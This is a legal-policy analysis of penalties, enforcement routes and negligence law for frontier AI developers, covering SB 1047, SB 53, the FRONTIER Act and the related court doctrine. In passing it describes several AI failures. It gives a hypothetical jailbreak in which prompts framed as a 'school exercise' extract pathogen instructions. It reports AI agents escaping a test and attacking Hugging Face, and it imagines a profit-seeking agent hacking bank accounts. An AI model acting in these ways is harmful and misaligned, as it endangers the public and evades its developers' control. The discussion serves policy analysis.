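Now suppose that a safety programme costing $0.5 billion a year would remove the risk. Omitting it is plainly negligent under the Hand test, because it costs a quarter of the expected harm it prevents. A developer that cared only about money would still omit it, since it would save $0.5 billion and expect to lose $0.2 billion. If the disaster happened, a court would find the developer negligent, but the victims would recover only a tenth of their losses.

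A penalty for the risk itself avoids this problem because it can be far smaller than the harm. It has to raise the developer's expected loss from skipping the programme by at least $0.3 billion. If the state has a 50% chance of catching the developer, a fine of $0.6 billion is enough, and a company worth $20 billion can pay that.

The calculation assumes that the company's leaders don't care about killing people or losing their careers, which is too cynical about most of them. The gap also narrows as developers get richer. A company worth $200 billion could in principle pay for the whole disaster, though its shares might be worth very little by the time the victims won their case.

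### What the early drafts of SB 1047 allowed

As introduced in February 2024, *SB 1047* would have punished violations with a civil penalty that the attorney general would recover in court. By June the bill had two kinds of remedy with different conditions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection:

- Court orders and damages. A court could order a developer to stop what it was doing, shut the model down or delete its weights, and could award damages to people it had injured. These remedies were available only in response to harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".
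- Civil penalties. A developer could have to pay up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. The committee's summary attaches no condition of harm or imminent risk.

If a developer had spent $500 million on a model, excluding salaries, it could have faced a $50 million penalty for skipping a required test, even if the model had never harmed anyone. Under the July text, a court could also have ordered the developer to modify the model, according to Foley & Lardner.

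### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

Anthropic sent its objections to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on July 23 (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it substantially. Anthropic wanted lawmakers to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with "a deterrence model", in which fear of the consequences of failure would lead developers to adopt strong safety protocols. *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, an online discussion of the letter, quotes a request that the legislature hold companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". According to the quoted passage, such catastrophes are still hypothetical and developers are still working out the best ways to prevent them.

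This argument is a version of Shavell's first factor. Officials who choose safety measures while the field is changing may choose the wrong ones, and companies would then spend money on compliance instead of safety. A company that has to pay for a disaster can keep improving its precautions without asking permission.

One argument for penalizing unreasonable risk before anyone is harmed is that a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and no payment compensates the dead. The threat of damages is therefore weakest as a deterrent for the events that SB 1047 was about. It works better for harms a developer can afford to pay for, such as a $50 million cyberattack. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that regulation that waits for concrete harms would almost certainly come too late.

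Anthropic's objection also applies more to detailed rules than to a duty of care, because the state can enforce a duty of care before anyone is harmed without choosing which tests developers run. But a developer may not know whether its precautions were reasonable until the attorney general sues.

### What the August amendments changed

News reports described the August amendments as a near-complete concession. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* also reported this, but added that the attorney general could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. Wiener said he believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns.

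The attorney general kept more power than these reports suggest. Under the text that the California Legislature sent to the governor, a developer could face the 10% and 30% penalties if its violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, even if the harm was not catastrophic. The penalties also applied to a violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. thezvi calls them "post-harm" fines, which leaves out that last case.

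The amendments roughly swapped the conditions for fines and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. In June, the state could fine a developer for any violation but needed to show an imminent risk to get an injunction. By September, the final bill required harm or an imminent risk for a fine, but neither for an injunction. In its August letter, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that enforcement before harm had become substantially narrower, but still considered the power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach".

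Injunctions can stop a dangerous release, but they deter very little, because a careless company that expects at worst to be told to stop has little to lose by going ahead. The attorney general could also recover legal costs, but these would hardly affect a company that spends $100 million on a single model.

Other businesses could still have been fined without anyone being injured. The operator of a large computing cluster could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation if it failed to identify its customers, and so could an auditor who recklessly broke the auditing rules. But a developer that skipped its safety tests would have been fined only if the violation caused injury or loss, or created an imminent risk.

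#### When a risk is imminent

The bill did not define "imminent". The word ordinarily means that something is about to happen, which fits a model in the middle of a cyberattack. It fits less well when a company has published a model that can help make a biological weapon. The first misuse might come tomorrow or in three years, so a developer could argue that the danger is not imminent.

The attorney general could answer that the danger is imminent as soon as anyone can use the model, because a terrorist could then get help from it without any further step by the company. This reading would make the provision much more useful, since the weeks after a release may be the last chance to prevent harm. But a court might hesitate to adopt it, because almost any unreasonable risk from a release would then count as imminent, and the legislature evidently meant to narrow the penalties.

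#### Penalties as a share of training cost

The August text also reduced the base for calculating the penalty, from the whole cost of development excluding labour to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. For the cheapest covered models, which cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

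The bill's maximum penalties are too low to deter the developer in the insolvency example. If its model took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum would be $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, but the fine needed to make the safety programme worthwhile was $600 million. The attorney general might have reached a larger total by treating each failure as a separate violation, since the bill did not specify how to count violations.

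Weil, writing about the spring draft, objected to basing the maximum penalty on training cost at all, because that cost may be only weakly related to how much harm a model might do. Two models that each cost $400 million to train would carry the same maximum penalty, even if one gave expert help with weapons and the other mostly wrote advertisements. He wanted the penalty to depend on some measure of the risk. That would deter far better, but the state would have to prove the size of the risk as well as the violation. Training cost is easy to calculate, since the state could look up the price of computing power.

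SB 1047 also tried to stop companies from structuring themselves to avoid liability, such as by putting their most dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets. It would have let a court hold all the companies involved liable for the full amount if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the state could not otherwise collect. The provision would not have helped with a developer that was simply too small to pay for the harm it risked.

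California now fines developers without waiting for an injury, but for breaking specific rules rather than for creating an unreasonable risk. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue. It is much easier to prove that a company broke its framework than that it created an unreasonable risk, but the company largely chooses how demanding the framework is.

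### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes that courts use smaller accidents to penalize developers for risking a catastrophe, before one happens. Suppose a model helps a criminal do $10 million of damage, and the investigation shows that the same flaw could easily have led to a disaster. The court would award the victim $10 million in compensation and add punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Weil would base the punitive damages on the uninsurable risk the developer had created.

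In the insolvency example, expected harm exceeds expected liability by $1.8 billion a year. If a careless developer had a 50% chance each year of a revealing accident, punitive damages of $3.6 billion per accident would cover the difference. The developer could still pay, and the court could examine a real accident instead of relying only on predictions.

American law makes such awards difficult. The final version of SB 1047 allowed punitive damages only under California's general rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example would be 360 times the compensation.

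Courts sometimes uphold punitive damages that are many times larger than the actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award where the actual damages were $19,000, and several justices took into account the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. The punitive damages Weil proposes would be mostly for risks to such people, so a court might well strike them down.

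### A near miss

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to run a set of tests for biological risks before every release, then skips them to meet a deadline. For three weeks, anyone who presents a request as a school exercise can get working instructions from the model for spreading a dangerous pathogen. An outside researcher then reports the flaw, and the developer fixes it. Its logs show that nobody else had found the flaw, so by luck the release has hurt no one.

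| Rule | Likely consequence for the developer |
|---|---|
| Negligence law | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | A penalty of up to 10% of development costs, excluding labour |
| SB 1047, final version | A court order during the three weeks, and a penalty if the risk counted as imminent |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million for breaking its framework |
| Weil's punitive damages | None, because there is no victim to bring a case |
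| FRONTIER Act | A possible suspension during the three weeks, and up to $1 million a day for breaking its framework |

The punitive damages Weil supports require an accident, even if only a small one, so they would not apply to a risky release that has not yet caused one. He also supports civil penalties that charge developers for the risk in advance, and these would apply to such a release.

Emergency orders have the opposite weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can suspend a model but must justify the suspension if the developer asks for a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A suspension could have kept the model offline until the company fixed the flaw. But nobody in government knew about the flaw until it was gone, so only a penalty gives the company a reason to run the tests next time.

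### Hindsight and luck

Waiting for harm before imposing penalties makes the verdict depend on luck and can also distort it. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision whether to pay for a flood precaution. About a quarter of those who judged the decision in advance thought the city should take the precaution, while more than half of those told that a flood had since happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

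An official who judges a release before any disaster avoids the hindsight bias that a disaster would cause, which should appeal to developers. The near miss would still cause some. Once a researcher has shown that the words "school exercise" defeat the safeguard, the trick looks obvious, and it is easy to forget that the testers could have tried thousands of other phrases. A fair judge would ask what the skipped tests would probably have found.

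### Proving a risk without an accident

The attorney general would have to show that the release was dangerous even though it harmed no one. Experts could give the original version of the model the same requests and count how often it gave usable instructions. The test records that SB 1047 required would have made this easier. Employees could also have told the attorney general about an unreasonable risk without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law.

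Suppose the model gives usable instructions in 40 of 100 attempts. That proves that the model has a flaw, but it does not show how likely a terrorist was to find the flaw within three weeks, or to turn the instructions into a weapon. Drunk driving laws avoid a similar problem by setting a blood alcohol limit. The police do not have to prove that a particular driver was likely to crash, because decades of accidents have shown how alcohol affects driving. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to set a limit.

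A legislature can remove the need to estimate the risk by punishing the skipped test itself, as SB 53 does when the test was in the company's framework. A near miss after a skipped test is then an easy case. A much harder case would be a developer that ran every promised test but gave the work to two inexperienced people over a weekend. A duty of reasonable care would cover that conduct, and because competent testing costs little, proving the breach would not require an exact probability of harm.

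### Whether penalties discourage testing

A developer that looks for flaws after a release may find evidence against itself. Suppose the company's own staff had discovered the flaw in the near miss in the third week. Fixing it quietly would protect the public from then on, but the staff's report would prove that the model had been dangerous for three weeks. A company worried about a $50 million fine might decide not to look for flaws.

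The concern that penalties would discourage companies from looking for flaws is a good argument against penalising every flaw they find, but a weaker one against a duty of care. SB 1047 required testing before release, so a developer that did not test would already have been in breach. The bill banned the use of dangerous models but exempted reasonable evaluation, and a company that found a flaw before release and withheld the model would not have broken any rule by building it. Companies might still do just enough testing to satisfy the attorney general and stop before they found inconvenient flaws.

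American aviation regulation addresses a similar problem by rewarding disclosure. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. An AI statute could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports and fixes a flaw it found itself, and keep the full fine for one that hid the flaw or never ran the tests. The developer in the near miss would not qualify for the reduction, because an outsider found the flaw and the company had deliberately skipped its tests.

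## Enforcement by regulators, attorneys general or private plaintiffs

SB 1047 relied on California's attorney general to enforce its duty of care. The AI LEAD Act would also let injured people sue, and the bill senators negotiated in September 2026 reportedly relied on the commerce secretary. Statutes that word the duty identically could still work very differently, because these enforcers learn of different breaches and have different powers to address them.

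| | Federal agency | State attorney general | Private plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Can employ specialists full time | Mostly general lawyers, who hire experts for a case | Hires experts for a case |
| Access to evidence | Can demand records without suspecting a breach | Can usually demand records before suing | Gets records only after a judge lets the case proceed |
| Incentive to sue | Depends on the administration | Strong when voters care | Strong when losses are large, absent when nobody is hurt |
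| Consistency | One policy, until the next election | Up to 50 policies | Varies with the judge and jury |
| Risk of capture | High, with so few companies to oversee | Moderate | Low |
| Speed | Days for an emergency order, years for a disputed case | Usually months or years | Years, starting after the injury |

An agency's main advantages are its expertise and its access to evidence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the Commerce Department already has AI safety researchers. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate a company even "just because it wants assurance" that the company is obeying the law.

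Regulatory capture is a serious risk because the regulator would probably recruit specialists from the few companies it oversees, and many would expect to return to them. The framework from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules and suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the law too. State enforcement is probably the better protection, since attorneys general can act when the agency is too friendly with the industry or when the president tells it to hold back.

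### Penalties and the right to a jury

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to hold its own hearings, without a jury, to fine people for securities fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy mattered most, because a civil penalty punishes the defendant, and historically courts with juries imposed such punishment. The close resemblance between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result.

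The court had earlier let agencies impose penalties under statutes that did not resemble any common-law claim. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), for instance, it upheld fines for breaking federal workplace safety rules. A duty of reasonable care is much harder to fit into that exception because it comes from negligence law. An agency would almost certainly need a jury to fine a laboratory for carelessness, but it might not need one to fine a laboratory for skipping a specific test that a regulation requires.

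The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) offers agencies a partial solution. The Federal Communications Commission found that two phone companies had failed to take reasonable steps to keep their customers' locations confidential, and assessed penalties of about $57 million and $47 million. The court upheld the procedure 8–1 because neither company had to pay until the government proved its case to a jury, which would consider the facts afresh.

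An AI agency could investigate a developer, conclude that it had been careless and set a penalty. The developer could then ignore the order and wait for a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such a statute should not charge interest on the unpaid penalty or let the agency use it against the developer in other matters. It also points out that the Justice Department might decline to sue, though Congress could let the agency bring its own cases. In court, the agency's specialists would testify as witnesses, and the jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

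*Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties, but some courts have extended it to other remedies. Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) describes a 20-year FTC order that barred Intuit from advertising its tax software deceptively. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the order and held that the FTC must bring such claims in federal court. A company can challenge an FTC order wherever it does business, so an AI developer with customers in Texas could choose the Fifth Circuit.

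Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* argues that this reading is too broad and that the Supreme Court has signalled as much. Its author works for a group that filed a brief supporting the FCC's position, so the view is partisan, but the eight-to-one vote gives it some support. The Court has agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, which could clarify when agencies can still decide cases themselves.

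### Who decides what "reasonable care" means

For 40 years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

If an AI agency announced that "reasonable care" requires 60 days of outside testing before a release, a court would consider the agency's opinion but could reject it. Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly giving the agency power to make rules, and the Supreme Court has acknowledged that words such as "reasonable" may also leave an agency some discretion. The FRONTIER Act would grant explicit power, giving the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

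*Loper Bright* might also make it harder for companies to complain that a duty is vague. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel company's systems three times and took payment card information from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued under a statute that bans "unfair" practices without mentioning computer security, alleging that the company lacked basic protections such as firewalls and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both username and password. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it which protections were necessary.

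The Third Circuit rejected the fair-notice objection. A company is entitled to "ascertainable certainty" about its obligations when a court defers to an agency's interpretation. When the court interprets an economic statute itself, the company lacks fair notice only if the standard is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Since *Loper Bright*, courts interpret such statutes themselves, so the second test, which requires less notice, should usually apply.

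A statutory duty of reasonable care would probably pass that test. Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor* quotes the court's explanation that unfairness involves weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security, which is close to the Hand test. But Wyndham's alleged failings were unusually basic. A laboratory that had run serious tests and missed an unfamiliar danger could argue more convincingly that it could not have known it was breaking the law.

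### Orders to be reasonable

A court order has to be much more specific than a statutory duty, which can be vague. A music-sharing program on a billing manager's computer at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, exposed a file of 9,300 people's personal information to strangers. The FTC found the company's security unreasonable and ordered it to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

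In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit held that an FTC order requiring LabMD to maintain a reasonable data-security programme was unenforceable. The court imagined the FTC returning to complain that the programme lacked some measure, x. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes x, LabMD's equally qualified expert would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding between them. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was managing the business.

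An order telling an AI developer to "take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm" would have the same defect. A court could, however, enforce an order to keep a particular monitoring system running, or to withhold a model until an outside evaluator had completed specified tests. The Eleventh Circuit thought a narrow order to stop LabMD's employees from installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

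The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security had broken the law. Their decision therefore does not prevent a legislature from imposing a general duty or an enforcer from suing over a past breach. But under it, anyone seeking an order must know which precautions to ask for, which gives an advantage to an agency with its own specialists. A specific order will also go out of date as models change, and the agency will have to return to court to revise it.

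### The FTC's record on data security

The FTC's data-security cases are the closest American example of a regulator enforcing a general duty to be reasonable. The agency began bringing cases over unfair security practices in 2005, and companies settled the vast majority of them. With few court decisions available, companies for years had to work out what was reasonable from the FTC's complaints and settlements.

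Scholars disagree about how well this worked. Breaux and Baumer (2011) examined 19 enforcement actions over ten years and extracted 39 security requirements, so a diligent company could learn a good deal from them. Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued that the settlements had become a kind of common law, which privacy lawyers studied much as they would study court decisions. Hurwitz (2016) replied that real common law comes from disputes that both sides argue before a judge who must give reasons.

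Hurwitz's criticism is persuasive on one point. The FTC's complaint against Wyndham listed failings that were unreasonable when "taken together", so another company could not tell whether fixing half of them would be enough. But the complaint still identified bad practices, and the FTC had also published a guidebook recommending specific protections. An AI agency could do the same at little cost.

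The agency would have fewer cases to learn from. Thousands of companies hold customer data, but only a handful train frontier models, and those few might produce one contested case every few years. The agency would have to develop the standard of care largely through guidance, incident reports and audits, rather than through repeated settlements as in data security.

The FTC's experience also provides little evidence about penalties. It can usually fine a company only for breaking an existing order or knowingly breaking a rule, so a company that acts unreasonably for the first time normally receives an order about its future conduct. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting money back for consumers. The remaining method required the FTC to show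 that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would rarely be true of careless safety testing.

Disputed cases were also slow. The FTC received LabMD's file in 2009, filed its complaint in 2013 and issued its order in 2016. The court vacated the order in 2018, after LabMD had gone out of business. Frontier developers replace their models far more often than every nine years.

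Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) warned that most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements contained similar language. In 2020 the agency said it had started writing more specific orders, with requirements such as encryption and yearly staff training.

### Private plaintiffs and the need for an injury

Congress could give everyone a right to sue a developer that creates an unreasonable risk, but federal courts would turn most of those people away. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or serious criminals because their names resembled names on a government list. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that someone would see the mistake, but had not shown that the risk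 harmed them.

Someone who lived through the release of a dangerous model without being harmed would be in the same position as the 6,332 class members. The court left open the possibility of an injunction against a future harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but a tiny chance of dying in an attack, shared with the whole population, is unlikely to qualify. State courts follow their own rules on standing, so a state legislature could allow such suits in state court.

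Injured plaintiffs have difficulty proving their claims. Nobody can find the fault by inspecting the model's weights, so an expert has to repeat the request with the same model version, settings and system prompt, which the company may have since replaced. Answers to the same request also vary by chance, so a single harmful conversation doesn't show whether the model fails once in ten attempts or once in a million.

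A negligence claim makes the plaintiff's case somewhat easier to prove, because it is about the company's conduct. An email in which a manager cancels a test may be more useful than any explanation of the model's behaviour, though the plaintiff still has to get that email.

The advantage of private plaintiffs is that no official can tell them to drop a case. Their lawyers often work for a share of the award, so they will sue over a large loss even when the government is friendly to the defendant. They have much less reason to sue over a loss of $2,000 unless they can combine many such claims.

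### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue without finding an injured client. An attorney general enforcing state law in state court also does not have to show the concrete harm that *TransUnion* requires in federal court. The main constraint is money, because a long case against a frontier developer would require AI experts and a large legal team, and the same office may also be handling consumer fraud, criminal appeals and the state's own defence. States can share the cost, and cooperation of this kind produced the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

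Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which encourages action on popular causes, such as protecting children from chatbots, but offers less reward for checking whether a developer's biological tests were adequate. Enforcement also depends on which party holds the office. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, so those states could enforce the same law quite differently from January. An attorney general may also hesitate to pursue a company that employs thousands of local people, a particular concern for California.

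The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce a single federal standard. According to Rep. Trahan's office, state attorneys general who opt in would receive audit reports and could sue for the bill's daily penalties, as could the US attorney general. This would keep the benefit of several enforcers without creating 50 versions of the rules, though the enforcers would still differ on when to sue.

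### One breach, three routes

Suppose a statute requires reasonable care and lets regulators, attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue. A developer turns off the system that detects users planning cyberattacks because it slows the product down. An engineer objects in writing. In the fifth week after the system is turned off, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital chain, which loses $30 million. The criminal also copies 400,000 patients' records, but nobody has misused them yet.

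| Enforcer | How it finds out | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | From the engineer, an audit or an incident report, perhaps before the attack | A specific order to turn the system back on, and a penalty after a jury trial |
| State attorney general | From the hospital's notice of the data theft, or from the engineer | A court order and a penalty under state law |
| Hospital | From the attack, though it must still trace the model | Compensation for its $30 million loss |
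| Patients | From the hospital's letter | Probably little in federal court until someone misuses their records |

Only the agency has a good chance of preventing the attack, and only if someone tells it about the system or it regularly inspects the company. The engineer's warning would be valuable evidence for everyone, but the hospital would not see it until well into its lawsuit. If the criminal had never appeared, the attorney general would probably not have heard about the breach unless the engineer came forward.

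A penalty goes to the government, so it doesn't compensate a victim, such as a hospital harmed by an AI system, unless the statute directs some of the money to victims. The hospital can be compensated if it sues the developer itself, but the case may end in a private settlement from which other developers learn nothing.

### Agencies that investigate and courts that decide

Several proposals split enforcement between an agency and a court. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, as Reuters reported it, the commerce secretary could demand evidence and a court could review a decision to block a model. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before a model is blocked, and Baker Botts says the Commerce Department is the only federal agency that could seek a suspension.

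Going to a judge first can be quick, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency requires it. The order ordinarily lasts up to 14 days. If Anthropic's draft allows this procedure, the delay would be a smaller problem than convincing a judge who knows little about AI.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., could hear challenges to an emergency order. A laboratory could not take its case to the Fifth Circuit, and one group of judges would gain experience with these disputes.

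None of these arrangements does much for victims who lack evidence, but a rule like one in antitrust law could help. When the government wins an antitrust case in court, injured businesses can use the judgment as initial proof in their own lawsuits, and the defendant must then rebut it. A similar rule for AI would let the hospital rely on the agency's proof that turning off the monitoring system was careless, though the hospital would still have to prove that the system would have stopped the attack. The rule would also give developers another reason to settle with the agency, because under the antitrust rule a settlement reached before any testimony does not count as proof.

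## How a statutory duty would fit with existing negligence law

Negligence law already applies to AI developers, so a legislature that enacts a duty of care has to decide what happens to the claims people can bring now. A statute could make those claims much easier to win, leave them unchanged or abolish them, depending on its wording.

### The case for building on negligence

Besides a criminal's misuse of a model, van der Merwe and colleagues describe two situations in which a developer is plausibly liable today. In one, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. In the other, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, though neither the user nor the developer intended it to. They published these examples in 2024, two years before OpenAI's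 agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability because a single model can write software, do research and serve customers. More specialised doctrines assume a particular kind of activity or relationship. Product liability generally assumes that somebody sold something. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Some scholars would extend it to models, but a model is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Negligence depends mainly on whether the company took reasonable care. A developer could therefore be liable for giving a dangerous model to a customer it had reason to distrust, even if the model worked as designed and so was not defective.

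His argument compares negligence with other kinds of liability, not with regulation. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately fix that. He therefore also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

### What negligence law leaves out

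Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a town's water-treatment plant and raises the dose of a caustic chemical. A resident drinks the water, burns her throat and spends two weeks in hospital. A café owner has to close for a week and loses her takings, but suffers no injury or property damage.

The café owner probably has no negligence claim against the developer, because courts recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. One careless act can cost thousands of people money, and judges worry about creating unlimited liability. The duty to prevent purely emotional harm is also narrow. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that foreseeably talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress.

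He wants courts to extend the duty of care to some of these losses. Under his main proposal, developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person performed them. Another option is a duty not to release models that violate clear safety expectations. Either duty would help the distressed child or a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent. The café owner's claim would still be doubtful, because she is a bystander to the crime and the model may only have written code for the person who committed it.

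The resident has a physical injury, so her difficulties are different:

- Misuse by a third party. The developer will argue that the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation. That argument is weak if the attack was foreseeable, as it probably was, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a pliable concept, and that some judges call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because it would be "enormous" or "indeterminate".
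- Proof of causation. She has to find out which model the criminal used and show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. That removes one argument, but she must still prove the connection.
- Contracts. A contract can sometimes limit the duty of care. The resident never agreed to anything, so the developer's terms do not bind her. If the water company was a customer of the developer, however, it may have signed away much of its own claim.

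### Where the current lawsuits stand

Most of the suits against developers concern chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused his death and blamed his misuse of it. Duty is probably easier for the parents to establish, since their son was OpenAI's own user. Causation is harder because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state.

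*First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025, is closer to the water-plant example because the victim was not the user. The complaint alleges that the chatbot validated a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty and whether her son's crime breaks the chain of causation.

Ramakrishnan lists about a dozen such cases in his 2026 article. He cites a court ruling only for *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. For the others, including *Raine*, he cites only complaints, so the courts had apparently not yet decided the questions of duty and causation. The judge in *Garcia* had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so the ruling shows that a developer can be liable for a user's suicide, but not that the evidence would have proved liability in that case. The defendants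 then agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases.

Settlements compensate families without creating precedents. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and a final ruling can take years or decades. Courts may therefore be slow to fill the gaps.

Ramakrishnan thinks that plaintiffs with cases as extreme as *Raine* could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, but that the cost of finding it lowers their settlements and may deter some from suing. He proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer that the developer was careless from the fact alone that its model plainly misbehaved. A stricter version would make the developer prove that it was careful. The doctrine would help the water plant's victims much less, because a model that writes code for a user who hides his purpose has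 not plainly malfunctioned.

### A duty alongside existing claims

Suppose the legislature had required the developer of the model used against the water plant to take reasonable care to prevent its models from enabling cyberattacks, and to have outsiders test each model's hacking ability before release. Such a statute could affect the resident's negligence claim in four ways.

The simplest approach is for the statute to leave existing negligence claims unchanged. A public official could enforce the statute, while an injured person could still sue for negligence. That person could sue under the statute itself only if the legislature gave them that right. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have rarely inferred a right to sue that Congress did not write into a law.

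The statute might help a plaintiff suing in negligence. Section 38 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lets courts rely on a statute in deciding whether someone has a duty to protect others. A judge who was unsure whether developers must guard against criminals could follow the statute on that question.

### Breach as proof of negligence

Under the rule of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as a failure to take reasonable care. Section 14 of the *Restatement* applies the rule if three conditions hold:

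- The defendant violated the statute without an excuse.
- The legislature designed the statute to protect against the type of accident that happened.
- The victim belongs to the class of people it was meant to protect.

If the developer never commissioned the hacking test, the resident would probably satisfy all three. The jury would not have to weigh the cost of the test against the risk. The resident would still have to prove causation by showing that the test would have revealed the danger and led to a safeguard that would have stopped the criminal. States differ on how much a violation proves. In California, for example, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut.

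The rule gives the resident almost no help if the statute imposes only a general duty. To prove that the developer broke a law requiring reasonable care, she would have to prove that it did not take reasonable care, which she already has to do in an ordinary negligence case. A statute helps her most when it contains specific requirements. This is a good reason to combine a general duty with a few specific ones, as SB 1047 did.

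A bill that covers only catastrophes might also fail to support a negligence claim for a smaller injury. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had not provided the animal pens that the law required, and waves washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer lost because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading. An AI developer could similarly argue that lawmakers meant to prevent mass casualties, not one resident's burned throat. The resident could reply that lawmakers did mean to prevent attacks on water plants, and that this one differed only in how many people drank the water. Her argument seems better, but a legislature could settle the question by adding a sentence that says whether the duty covers smaller injuries.

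It is also uncertain whether a developer that violates a law such as SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework is negligent per se, because judges may hesitate to treat a company's own promise like a rule lawmakers chose.

A legislature can prevent plaintiffs from using a violation of a statute as the basis for a negligence suit. California's consumer privacy law, for instance, bars them from basing a private suit under any other law on a violation of it.

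### Compliance as evidence or a defence

Obeying a statute does not normally protect a defendant from a negligence claim. Under section 16 of the *Restatement*, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have done more. For example, a motorist who drives at the speed limit in thick fog can be negligent.

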